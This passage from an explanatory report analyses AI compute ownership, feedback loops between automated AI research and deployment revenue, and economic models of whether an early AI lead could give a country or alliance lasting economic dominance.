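Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, though Google and Amazon design their own. By the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had the computing power of about 20 million H100s, an Nvidia model that analysts use as a unit. Perhaps 16 million H100-equivalents were installed and running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the 20 million total and Meta about a tenth.

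OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers with the most ambitious public plans for automated research, own very little of the hardware they use. The table gives Epoch's estimates of how much hardware each of the five largest developers used in December 2025 for research, training and serving users.

| Developer | Computing power used, in H100-equivalents (90 percent range) | Main source |
|---|---|---|
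| OpenAI | 1.7 million (1.3–2.2 million) | Rented from cloud companies, including Microsoft |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million (1.0–2.5 million) | Owned by Google |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million (0.8–1.7 million) | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million (0.6–1.6 million) | Owned by Meta, with some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million (0.55–0.7 million) | Mostly its own data centers in Memphis |

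Google DeepMind probably used less than half of the computing hardware its parent company owned. Google rents out much of the rest and also needs chips for services such as recommending content. If automated research made computing power for experiments much more valuable, Google could move chips to DeepMind, while OpenAI and Anthropic would have to find someone willing to rent them more chips.

They have so far found willing suppliers, even among their competitors. Google sells computing power to both companies while developing its own Gemini models. In 2026, Anthropic also agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025, and Epoch thinks the price may include a large premium. In return, SpaceXAI gives up chips that it could have used for its own research.

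OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. By May 2026, hourly chip rental prices had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year, and Epoch considers demand from OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Chip owners were therefore already earning more from the developers' growth.

Higher prices do not give any single owner control over a developer. Anthropic uses chips designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and rents from several companies, which makes a dispute with any one of them easier to survive. OpenAI has also added Google and Amazon as suppliers. A supplier has the most leverage when spare chips are scarce everywhere and a contract is about to end.

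For now, OpenAI and Anthropic can expand their computing capacity faster than the world's supply of chips grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch estimates that they used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating capacity at the end of 2025. If they started with 20 percent and their capacity quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, they would use about 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. Their growth would then depend on how quickly the industry could make chips and power new data centers. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and Epoch thinks developers could sustain fourfold growth beyond that point only if AI dramatically sped up the whole economy.

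## How do research and deployment strengthen each other?

Developers need chips to automate research, and they buy or rent those chips with money from customers and investors, who pay because research keeps improving the product. The research loop and the deployment loop therefore run through the same companies and much of the same hardware. A loop too weak to sustain itself may keep going with help from the other.

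### How can two weak loops make a strong one?

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy with several research sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Better software might help engineers design chips, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. The economy's output also pays for research, so anything that makes the economy larger can increase research budgets.

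In this model, growth is "explosive" when the growth rate keeps rising. (In Epoch's work on GATE, the word means growth above 30 percent a year.) Automating research strengthens both the links between sectors and the link through output. Growth becomes explosive if together they outweigh the effect of ideas becoming harder to find, even if neither kind of link is strong enough alone.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that making software 1 percent better increases its yearly improvement by only 0.7 percent, and that the same is true of chips. On its own, each would then grow more slowly in percentage terms as it got better. But suppose a 1 percent gain in either one also raises the other's yearly improvement by 0.4 percent. When both get 1 percent better, the yearly improvement of each rises by 1.1 percent, so percentage growth speeds up.

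Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. They assumed that AI does all software research and that automation in the other sectors reaches only 5 percent. The model then reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite in the equations, within six years. They report that the result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so it provides no evidence about whether or when that will happen. Its infinite growth is also an artefact of the mathematics. Ord showed that progress cannot become infinite if each round of improvement takes some minimum time. The simulation's most useful result is how little automation it needs outside software. Someone who expects AI to transform research but barely touch other work for several years could still expect very fast growth.

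Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* puts the chance that each of three loops would sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. Chip production is the closest to the deployment loop, because making more chips takes money, equipment and labor from the wider economy. It is also slow, because it requires new factories. The estimates are judgements supported by qualitative arguments. They also draw on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, who co-wrote the paper with Davidson, so the estimates are not an independent check on that paper.

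### Why might weak links slow growth?

The economist Charles Jones expects a much slower acceleration. (He is not the Benjamin Jones whose formula for partly automated research appeared earlier.) In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that people have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links" and argues that large gains will come only after automation has removed the vast majority of them.

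Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how much the economy would gain if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of output, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

The table shows the gain for all software, which makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, and for all cognitive labor, which makes up an estimated third.

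| Elasticity of substitution | Gain in output from infinitely productive software | Gain in output from infinitely productive cognitive labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, infinitely productive cognitive labor would raise output by less than 20 percent. The gain is this small partly because, in this calculation, the people whose work AI takes over do no other work. If they all moved to the remaining tasks, output could rise by up to about 80 percent.

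These calculations hold the set of automated tasks fixed. For the longer run, Jones and Tonetti built a growth model that contains both loops. Output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more of the work in both production and research, a cycle they call a flywheel. They ran the model at two speeds, based on how much faster machines have improved than people at the tasks each does.

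| | Machines improve as in American business overall | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement of machines relative to people | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
| Growth in income per person | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% a year by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | Infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

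Growth accelerates in both cases, but slowly. Even when the whole economy improves like the computer industry, the explosion takes about 40 years from the simulation's start in 2020.

The historical figures behind the model are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines had taken over in each period, and they call this measurement "heroic". If automation had gone half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their lower bound for the 3.6 points would fall to 0.1. Their elasticity of 0.3 is half of GATE's default, so bottlenecks are much more severe in their model. They label the paper preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

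*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between the two groups largely to weak links. Both groups expect AI to improve. Jones accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly but expects this to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026).

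### Why do the two models give such different dates?

In the models, research and output feed each other, but the models differ partly in how quickly AI takes over new tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's fast case, the share of tasks that only people do initially shrinks by about 4 percent a year. By Anthropic's own rating, the share of its AI research and development that AI did not lead fell by about a quarter in roughly six months. Leading a task under supervision falls short of automating it, but if the rest of the economy moved at even a fraction of that speed, Jones and Tonetti's fast case would be too slow.

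Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes a similar objection. The post cites a version of the fast case in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent because he thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

The models also treat AI research differently. Jones and Tonetti use a single process for all automation, so AI research cannot advance faster than everything else. They assume that ideas become harder to find at the rate estimated for the whole American economy, which implies a return to research effort of about one third. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a return of about 1 for AI software.

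The starting speed matters even more. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for the number of years until growth becomes infinite:

1 / ((Φ − 1) × g).

Here g is the initial growth rate and Φ is the strength of the feedback, which was 1.1 in the example of software and chips. Their fast case has a Φ of 2.06 and starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year, which gives 23 years. In the full model, the explosion takes longer because of weak links. AI software starts out growing much faster, since its efficiency has roughly tripled every year. At that rate, a Φ of only 1.15 would produce an explosion in six years, while an economy growing at 4.2 percent with the same Φ would need about 160 years.

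These figures illustrate the formula and do not come from Davidson and colleagues' simulation. Still, they suggest that a growth model can produce very early dates with only modest feedback if its fast-moving software sector has enough influence over the other sectors. It is harder to establish how much influence software actually has. Computer hardware improved enormously for decades without similar improvement in everything else, which supports Jones. But unlike earlier software, AI could eventually do the work that used to hold progress back.

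Even in Jones and Tonetti's slower case, the deployment loop, in which extra output is reinvested in more machines, accounts for about a third of Φ. Φ is 0.95 in that case, just below the level at which growth would explode, and would be only about 0.6 without the loop.

An attacker does not need AI that is good at everything, because a chain fails if one link breaks. Jones warns that someone could use AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Automated research could therefore give a company or state dangerous capabilities years before it made the economy much richer.

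### Could a company's income complete the research loop?

A developer does not have to wait for the whole economy to grow. If better AI brings in more money, the developer can buy more chips and use them to make its AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues include this in an extended version of their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which has three parts:

research loop + training loop + experiment loop > 1.

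The *research loop* is the one estimated without any growth in income. In the *training loop*, more capable AI brings in money for larger training runs or more data, which make AI more capable directly. In the *experiment loop*, the extra money buys computing power for testing ideas and running AI researchers, which leads to better software.

The condition applies to the world economy if "income" means total output, and can also apply to one company if "income" means its revenue or, more broadly, the budget it can spend on AI. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect on individual companies is already obvious and may accelerate AI even without a large effect on the wider economy.

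They have not estimated the extended condition, but their other figures allow a rough illustration. Their numbers put the research loop at no more than about 0.56, so the other two loops would have to supply the remaining 0.44. Let b be the growth in a developer's budget for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and let s be the share of its research spending that goes to computing power. Leaving out data, and keeping their values of 6.5 for the capability gain and 1 for the return to research, the condition becomes

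0.56 + 6.5 × b + 6.5 × b × s > 1.

If the experiment loop contributes nothing, a developer's budget would need to grow by more than about 6.8 percent for every point its AI gains. If computing power makes up two thirds of research spending, that threshold falls to about 4.1 percent.

Developers' revenue has been growing at about that rate. Cunningham and colleagues cite revenue growth of around threefold a year, with outliers such as Anthropic, and Epoch AI's index has risen by about 15 points a year, so revenue has grown by ln(3) / 15 ≈ 0.073, or about 7 percent, per index point. The next table adds up the loops, with two less favourable cases at the bottom.

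| | Training loop only | Training and experiment loops |
|---|---|---|
| Research loop | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Income loops | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Total | 1.04 | 1.35 |
| Total if better AI caused only half of the revenue growth | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Total if AI makes staff twice as productive, not four times | 0.76 | 1.07 |

On these figures, neither the research loop nor the income loops would sustain acceleration alone, but together they might. A company that automated research could therefore stall if it did not also sell its AI.

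The result is fragile. Revenue and capability have grown together, but sales teams, lower prices and customers who were slow to adopt earlier models could explain much of the revenue growth. If better AI caused only half of that growth, the total falls below 1 in both columns. The research loop is also probably weaker than 0.56, since that figure relies on Anthropic's claim of a fourfold productivity gain.

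The calculation also assumes that a developer can spend its extra money on chips without raising their price much. That is reasonable for a small company, but demand from OpenAI and Anthropic has probably already helped raise rental prices. Until chipmakers expand production, one developer can get more chips only if others get fewer. The income loops can therefore accelerate a leading developer without accelerating the industry as a whole.

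### How far does deployment pay for research now?

Investors still provide most of the money that developers spend. According to Cunningham and colleagues, current revenue covers only a small part of developers' budgets.

For now, much of the deployment loop therefore depends on investors' belief that customers will eventually pay for a more capable model. Their investment lets a developer fund research before that income arrives, so research can grow much faster than sales. It also makes the loop less reliable. Investors could lose confidence while the AI is still improving, for instance if a competitor offers something similar at a lower price, and the developer would then have to rely on revenue from customers. Cunningham and colleagues want to know how developers' financing costs change when their AI improves, which would show how strong this part of the loop is.

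Developers also collect only part of the value that their AI creates. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The answers implied that the benefit to users, beyond what they pay, is substantially larger than the companies' revenue. This slows the deployment loop, because the value that users keep doesn't pay for chips. A developer that kept more of the value could fund more research with the same technology.

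In the wider economy, the feedback loop between deployment and research is still very weak. In a survey of over 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise their firm's output by 0.8 percent over the next three. If the capabilities index keeps rising by 15 points a year, that is about 0.02 percent more output per point, hundreds of times less than the 4 to 7 percent per point that a developer's budget would need. Executives may be underestimating AI, but their forecasts would have to be far too low for economic growth to be funding the research loop already.

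Developers' budgets are growing mainly because AI is getting a larger share of the world's money, which can continue for only a few years at the present pace. If the nearly $1 trillion a year that companies spend on AI chips and data centers tripled annually, it would reach about a quarter of world output within three years. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies may "run out of GDP" before their AI has made the economy much more productive. Broad deployment therefore matters to the research view, even if research produces the better AI, because research budgets will have to grow more slowly unless AI substantially raises output within those few years.

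Political opposition could weaken the loop sooner. Local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, and the projects canceled over three years were worth $85 billion, according to figures from The Economist cited in the same paper. Cunningham and colleagues add that if AI progress still depends on more computing power, even minor obstacles to deployment will reduce revenue and slow later progress. A government could therefore slow automated research by restricting AI sales, without regulating the research itself.

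### Does deployment also supply useful data?

Customers may also provide data that developers cannot easily create themselves. Cunningham and colleagues' model includes a loop in which AI generates economic activity, the activity produces data, and the data improve the AI. This loop could matter most for work that a computer cannot check, such as business advice, whose quality may become clear only after a business follows it.

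If so, deployment would help with the capabilities that the research loop is least likely to improve. A developer that relied only on automated research might get AI that was excellent at programming and mathematics but mediocre at most other jobs. A developer with many customers could use their experience to make its AI more broadly useful.

There is little direct evidence for this. Beren Millidge argues that most progress in AI algorithms is really progress in data, including better filtering of training text. Cunningham and colleagues think such filtering gives a one-time boost, but that developers can keep producing new data for later stages of training and may be able to automate much of that work. A study by Ho and colleagues suggests that data will not become a bottleneck, because most new algorithms make better use of existing data. Developers publish almost nothing about what they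 spend on data, and none of these arguments shows how much of the useful data comes from customers.

### Should a chip serve customers or do research?

Income from customers pays for research over several years, but on any given day customers and researchers compete for the same chips. A developer can use a chip to answer customers' requests, to run AI systems that do research, or to test ideas and train the next model.

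Suppose a developer rents a chip for $2 an hour and could earn $3 an hour by using it to serve customers. Each hour spent serving customers would then pay for an hour and a half of research later. Serving customers first is therefore the better choice unless an hour of research now is worth more than an hour and a half later, as it might be in a close race. Rising rents also favour research now. If the rent goes up by 30 percent before the developer spends the money, the $3 buys only about 1.15 hours.

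Outside investment makes the choice between research and deployment easier, because a developer with enough money can rent chips for both. OpenAI seems to have done this, since by Epoch AI's estimates its research budget kept growing in 2025 even as customers got a larger share of its compute. This shift fits a company that needed to keep up with demand or expected better returns from sales, rather than one that was sacrificing customers to win a research race. But these figures end in 2025, before OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern.

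The share of OpenAI's research compute used for coding has increased 100-fold, which suggests that the company has quickly shifted its research budget towards AI labor. Even so, Cunningham and colleagues think running AI probably still accounts for a small part of research spending compared with staff and experiments, though no developer publishes the figure.

It would be one of the most informative numbers a developer could release, because it gives another estimate of the strength of the research loop. In a simple version of their model, the research gain equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI, times how much one extra index point adds to the work of each AI researcher. Older estimates put the second number at about 0.15 to 0.3. The next table multiplies the research gain by 6.5, as before, to get the loop's strength.

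| Share of research spending that runs AI | Strength of the research loop |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10–0.20 |
| 30% | 0.29–0.59 |
| 50% | 0.49–0.98 |
| 100% | 0.98–1.95 |

By this method, a developer would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI for the research loop to sustain itself. If it spent 10 percent, the loop would be far weaker than the 0.56 that Anthropic's productivity claim implies, and even adding the income loops would leave the total just short of 1. The estimates behind the table are out of date and combine two studies of different tasks, so the exact thresholds are unreliable. It is more plausible that better AI speeds up research more as developers use more of their chips to run AI researchers.

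Customers and automated AI researchers compete for chips, since both can use the same trained model on the same kinds of chip. A developer that found its AI researchers had become much more valuable could turn away some customers and use the chips for research almost immediately. Its research would speed up at first, but it would lose income that could have paid for later chips, unless investors were willing to make up the difference.

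## When does an early lead become lasting dominance?

A developer or country whose research and deployment strengthen each other may pull ahead of its rivals. How long it stays ahead depends on how quickly those rivals can copy its technology, build hardware and deploy AI. Earlier technologies offer some evidence, since several changed which countries were richest.

### Did great powers rise by inventing or by adopting?

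In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries overtook their rivals by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies. These technologies, such as electricity, are useful in most industries, but they can take decades to raise national output because companies have to redesign their work around them and train people to use them. In Ding's theory, the country that spreads such a technology fastest gains the most, even if another country invented it.

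Ding disputes an older theory, in which countries rise by dominating a few new industries, or "leading sectors". *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of Ding's book, quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's version of the theory, that great powers became dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". The research view of AI resembles this older theory, while the deployment view is closer to Ding's.

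One of Ding's cases is the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain in output per person and Germany stayed behind both. The older theory suggests Germany should have become the leading economy, because it made most of the world's synthetic dyes and was strong in steel and electrical equipment.

Ding attributes America's success largely to machine tools, which cut metal precisely enough for factories to make interchangeable parts. British engineers had invented many of the basic machines, but American companies used them more widely. Gunmakers adopted them early, followed by makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars. These industries needed similar machines, so an improvement made for one industry could soon help another. The United States also had many ordinary mechanical engineers, while Germany's strength was in chemistry, which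 was of little help to these industries. Common American standards for parts such as screws also made it easier for factories to work together.

Ding's other cases include Japan. In the 1980s, many people expected it to overtake the United States because it led in memory chips and consumer electronics. It never did, and Ding points to the wider spread of computers through the American economy as a reason.

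A handful of cases cannot settle the matter, and a defender of the older theory could reply that a leading sector can provide military power without making a country the richest. When a British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates in the First World War, German chemical companies made explosives from nitrogen in the air instead, using a process that had reached industrial scale only in 1913. This helped Germany keep fighting for years. The cases therefore support Ding's theory more strongly as an explanation of wealth than of every kind of power.

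AI could also spread faster than machine tools did. Machine tools helped make better machine tools, but people still had to design them and learn to use them. AI may be able to do some of that work itself, for example by writing the software that connects it to a company's records. That would speed up adoption everywhere and make a large supply of trained engineers less of an advantage.

### Is China betting on deployment?

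Ding told The Wire China that he thinks the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies. According to ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he argued in a 2023 paper that China does much worse at this than most accounts suggest.

China's government has since made the spread of AI a national goal. In August 2025 it released its "AI Plus" plan, the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025). The plan covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It sets these targets:

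- By 2027, more than 70 percent adoption of new AI devices and agents, and "broad and deep integration" of AI with all six fields.
- By 2030, more than 90 percent adoption, with AI a major source of economic growth.
- By 2035, a fully "intelligent" economy and society.

A follow-up plan for manufacturing, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (translated by CSET), calls for selecting 1,000 benchmark companies.

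This is close to the strategy that Ding's theory recommends. However, the adoption targets could reward factories for installing AI agents that don't increase production. The government also still supports research. It wants more computing power, data and talent for AI development, and science is one of the six fields. It also encourages open-source AI, which helps Chinese companies adopt new systems quickly but lets foreign rivals use them too. Encouraging open-source AI makes more sense for a country that expects to gain from using AI widely than for one that hopes to win by keeping the best AI to itself.

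### What turns a head start into dominance?

Ding's cases concern technologies that people had to improve and operate. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modelled what might happen with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he assumes can do any work that people can do. His RAND report compares a leader and a follower, which can be single countries or groups of allies, and tracks four gaps between them:

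- **Technology:** how good each side's AI is.
- **Deployment:** how widely each side uses AI in its economy.
- **Hardware:** how much capacity each side has to run AI, including chips, data centers and energy.
- **Capital:** how many other machines, buildings and equipment each side has.

Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so it is zero when the two sides are equal. With plenty of hardware, and once the initial head start has faded, the first two gaps change as follows:

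yearly change in T = a · T + b · D

yearly change in D = c · T + d · D

T is the technology gap and D is the deployment gap. The value of a is negative if copying by the follower tends to close the technology gap, and positive if better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can catch up, which Sytsma treats as an intelligence explosion. The value of b is how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, and c is how much improvements in AI increase its use. The value of d is always negative, because the follower gradually catches up in deployment.

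If a is positive, the gaps always widen. If a is negative, they widen only if b × c is greater than a × d. Suppose a and d are both −0.2, so that each gap would shrink by about 18 percent a year on its own, and a × d is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, b × c is only 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, b × c is 0.09 and the leader pulls further ahead, even though the follower keeps copying.

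Sytsma calls this loop a deployment flywheel. Other loops depend on whether there is enough hardware and how quickly investors respond to higher productivity, so the model has four cases.

| | Enough hardware | Too little hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment responds quickly** | The lead widens through an intelligence explosion or the deployment flywheel | The lead can also widen if the leader turns extra income into hardware quickly enough |
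| **Investment responds slowly** | The same conditions apply, but the income gap opens more slowly | The same hardware loop can operate, with delays in building up other capital |

A hardware shortage slows the leader down at first. But if the leader's higher income lets it build hardware faster than the follower, the shortage starts to protect the lead. More hardware allows more deployment, and the experience gained from deployment improves the technology and raises income again.

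The strength of this loop depends heavily on how much the leader invests. Sytsma considers extra AI infrastructure spending of 0.3 to 10 percent of a country's output each year. The table uses middling values for the other forces, with half of the technology gap closing on its own in 4.6 years and half of the hardware gap in 3.5 years. It shows how large b, the amount learned from deployment, must be for the lead to widen if investment responds quickly. Sytsma's simulations never set b above 1.

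| Extra spending on AI infrastructure | Minimum b for the lead to widen |
|---|---|
| 0.3% of output | 9.9 |
| 1% | 2.9 |
| 3% | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.15 |

In 2026, companies were spending nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centers, a little under 1 percent of world output. If all of that spending were in the United States, it would be about 3 percent of American output. One country could therefore be close to the level at which the hardware loop works while the world as a whole is still far from it. The conversion from spending to the strength of the loop is very rough, so the table is better for showing the effect of concentration than for finding an exact threshold.

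### How often did dominance arise in the simulations?

Nobody knows the true values of most of these forces, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In each run, the leader had a head start of three, six, 12 or 24 months, during which it had an outside advantage in technology, deployment and hardware. The simulation then followed both sides until year 20.

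In about 21 percent of the runs, the follower was on course to catch up. In another 28 percent, the model's conditions for a widening gap held, but by year 20 the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer. In the remaining 51 percent, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower. To get that far ahead in 20 years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

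| Length of head start | Hundredfold gap if investment responds quickly | Hundredfold gap if investment responds slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more likely, but the follower caught up in 20 to 24 percent of runs however long the head start was. In this model, the length of a lead mainly affects how extreme the outcome is, while whether the gap widens at all depends on the strength of the loops.

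These percentages depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for a, so they are not forecasts. Sytsma drew a evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, and that range alone gave about five in eight runs an intelligence explosion. An explosion always widens the gap in this model, so explosions account for most of the dominance. A narrower range could have made dominance rare or nearly certain.

The upper limit of 0.50 is largely a judgement. Sytsma starts from an estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles every six months, and supposes that automating research would make the doubling four times as fast. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the leader's extra progress survives copying. That gives about 0.53 a year, which he rounds down. He has no direct evidence for the one-quarter figure, although the speed of copying is central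 to the question. The calculation also gives the leader a steady yearly gain, whereas a positive value of a in the model means that the gain grows as the gap widens.

### Does dominance require an intelligence explosion?

Sytsma's central finding is that an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for a decisive economic advantage. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had an intelligence explosion. The hardware loop produced the gap in another 80, and the deployment flywheel in two. The flywheel so rarely produced the gap partly because rapid deployment usually used up the available hardware, after which the hardware loop took over.

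With *a* drawn evenly from its range, about 2,500 runs should have had an intelligence explosion and 1,500 should not. Nearly four in five of the runs with an explosion reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in 18 of those without. Deployment alone can therefore create extreme dominance in the model, but seldom within 20 years. The comparison may overstate the explosion's effect, because Sytsma counted every run with a positive *a* as an explosion, even if the other loops contributed a lot.

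With an intelligence explosion, the leader took about 10 years on average to become 100 times as rich as the follower. The other routes generally took longer, which would give the follower more time to respond. Sytsma tested two responses that began once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies it needs for more hardware. "Ecosystem containment" limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI, for instance through technical standards and government purchasing rules.

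| Response | Hundredfold gap averted, with an intelligence explosion | Hundredfold gap averted, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works much better against the slower loops because it weakens several of their links at once. If there is an intelligence explosion, even strong denial usually fails, delaying the hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average. The results without an explosion come from only about 80 runs, so small differences between them mean little.

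Sytsma concludes that acting early generally matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this best for intelligence explosions, where strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time if it began early enough. Without an explosion, strong denial still worked well when the leader was already five times as rich. But in practice, a much poorer follower could use denial only if it or its allies controlled something the leader still needed, such as chipmaking equipment.

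The model's results also depend heavily on the assumption that AI can fully replace human labor. Each AI worker does the work of one to 16 people, and the leader can add as many as its hardware allows without running short of human skills. The model has none of the "weak links" that Charles Jones expects to slow growth. Sytsma shows that dominance remains possible if AI replaces people only imperfectly, but additional AI then adds less to output while people are still important. His model therefore describes a possible later stage of AI, and the size and timing of its gaps should not be applied to current systems.

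The model also leaves out alliances, ordinary trade between the two sides and the possibility that the leader loses control of its AI. A hundredfold income gap also does not automatically mean political control. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a capacity for dominance and leaves open whether the leader would use that capacity or whether the attempt would succeed.

### Could one country outgrow all the others?

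Tom Davidson extends the economic argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), asking whether a country could gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage just by growing faster than everyone else. He calls his conclusions speculative.

His argument starts from the difference between steady and accelerating growth. If two economies both grow by 3 percent a year, their relative size never changes. But once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, the deployment loop could make larger economies grow faster in percentage terms, so a modest initial lead would keep getting bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

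Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k · Y₀ · t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant that is the same for every economy. Under this formula the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, and output becomes infinite when t reaches 1 / (k · Y₀).

Suppose the leader begins with 60 percent of world output and everyone else together has 40 percent. The leader would reach its limit at time 1 / (60k). The others would take 50 percent longer, reaching theirs at 1 / (40k).

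| Time elapsed, as a share of the time to the leader's limit | Growth of the leader's economy since the start | Growth of the others since the start | Leader's share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 60% |
| 50% | 2-fold | 1.5-fold | 67% |
| 90% | 10-fold | 2.5-fold | 86% |
| 99% | 100-fold | 2.9-fold | 98% |

No economy can become infinite, so the useful part of the table is the part before the limit. The leader's share rises only slowly at first. To reach 98 percent, its economy must grow 100-fold while the others less than triple. If shortages of materials or energy stopped growth from accelerating after the leader's economy had grown tenfold, the leader would be far ahead but would still have to deal with rivals producing a seventh of the world's output.

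The first objection Davidson considers is that trade among other countries could stop a leader from pulling away. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded freely with each other, they would form a bloc three times as large and outgrow it. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output to pull away from everyone else.

Davidson thinks a lead in AI could give the United States most of world output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. He must mean a rise relative to the rest of the world's output, since the United States already produces about a quarter of the total and that share can't grow eightfold. American output is now about one third of the rest of the world's, and if that ratio rose eightfold,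 the United States would produce 73 percent of the total. The British example also counts against lasting dominance, because other countries copied British technology and the United States eventually overtook Britain. An alliance might not need such a rise, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

Another difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and many other specialised suppliers. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. A leader might accept that loss if its economy could recover within months, or threaten to end trade in order to negotiate better terms. But the losses might not be equal. If the leader began with 60 percent of world output and its production fell to a fifth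 while everyone else's fell to a third, its share would drop to 47 percent, putting it on the losing side of the formula. A gradual separation would be less risky but would give other countries more time to respond.

Davidson takes copying more seriously than any other objection. The leader has to discover new technologies, while followers can imitate them, steal them or hire people who understand them. Even the graph OpenAI published when it announced its o1 model, showing how performance improved with more computing power, made similar models easier to build. Competitors can also train their AI on a commercial model's answers and reverse-engineer chips and robots.

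Trade would spread the technology further. If American AI systems showed workers in Germany how to make better robots in existing German factories, the new robots and the factories able to make more of them would be in Germany. The American government could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson therefore thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led alliance that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

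Members of such an alliance might worry that their allies would later leave them behind. If countries with 51 percent of world output can leave the other 49 percent behind, members with just over half of the alliance's output could then do the same to the other members. Davidson replies that a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold an alliance together, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away.

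He deliberately leaves military force out of the argument, a serious omission for a claim about world domination. Critics point out that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and about 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either because both have nuclear weapons. A large enough economic lead might eventually produce defences against those weapons, but that requires a technological breakthrough as well as a larger share of world output.

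### Could a single company do it?

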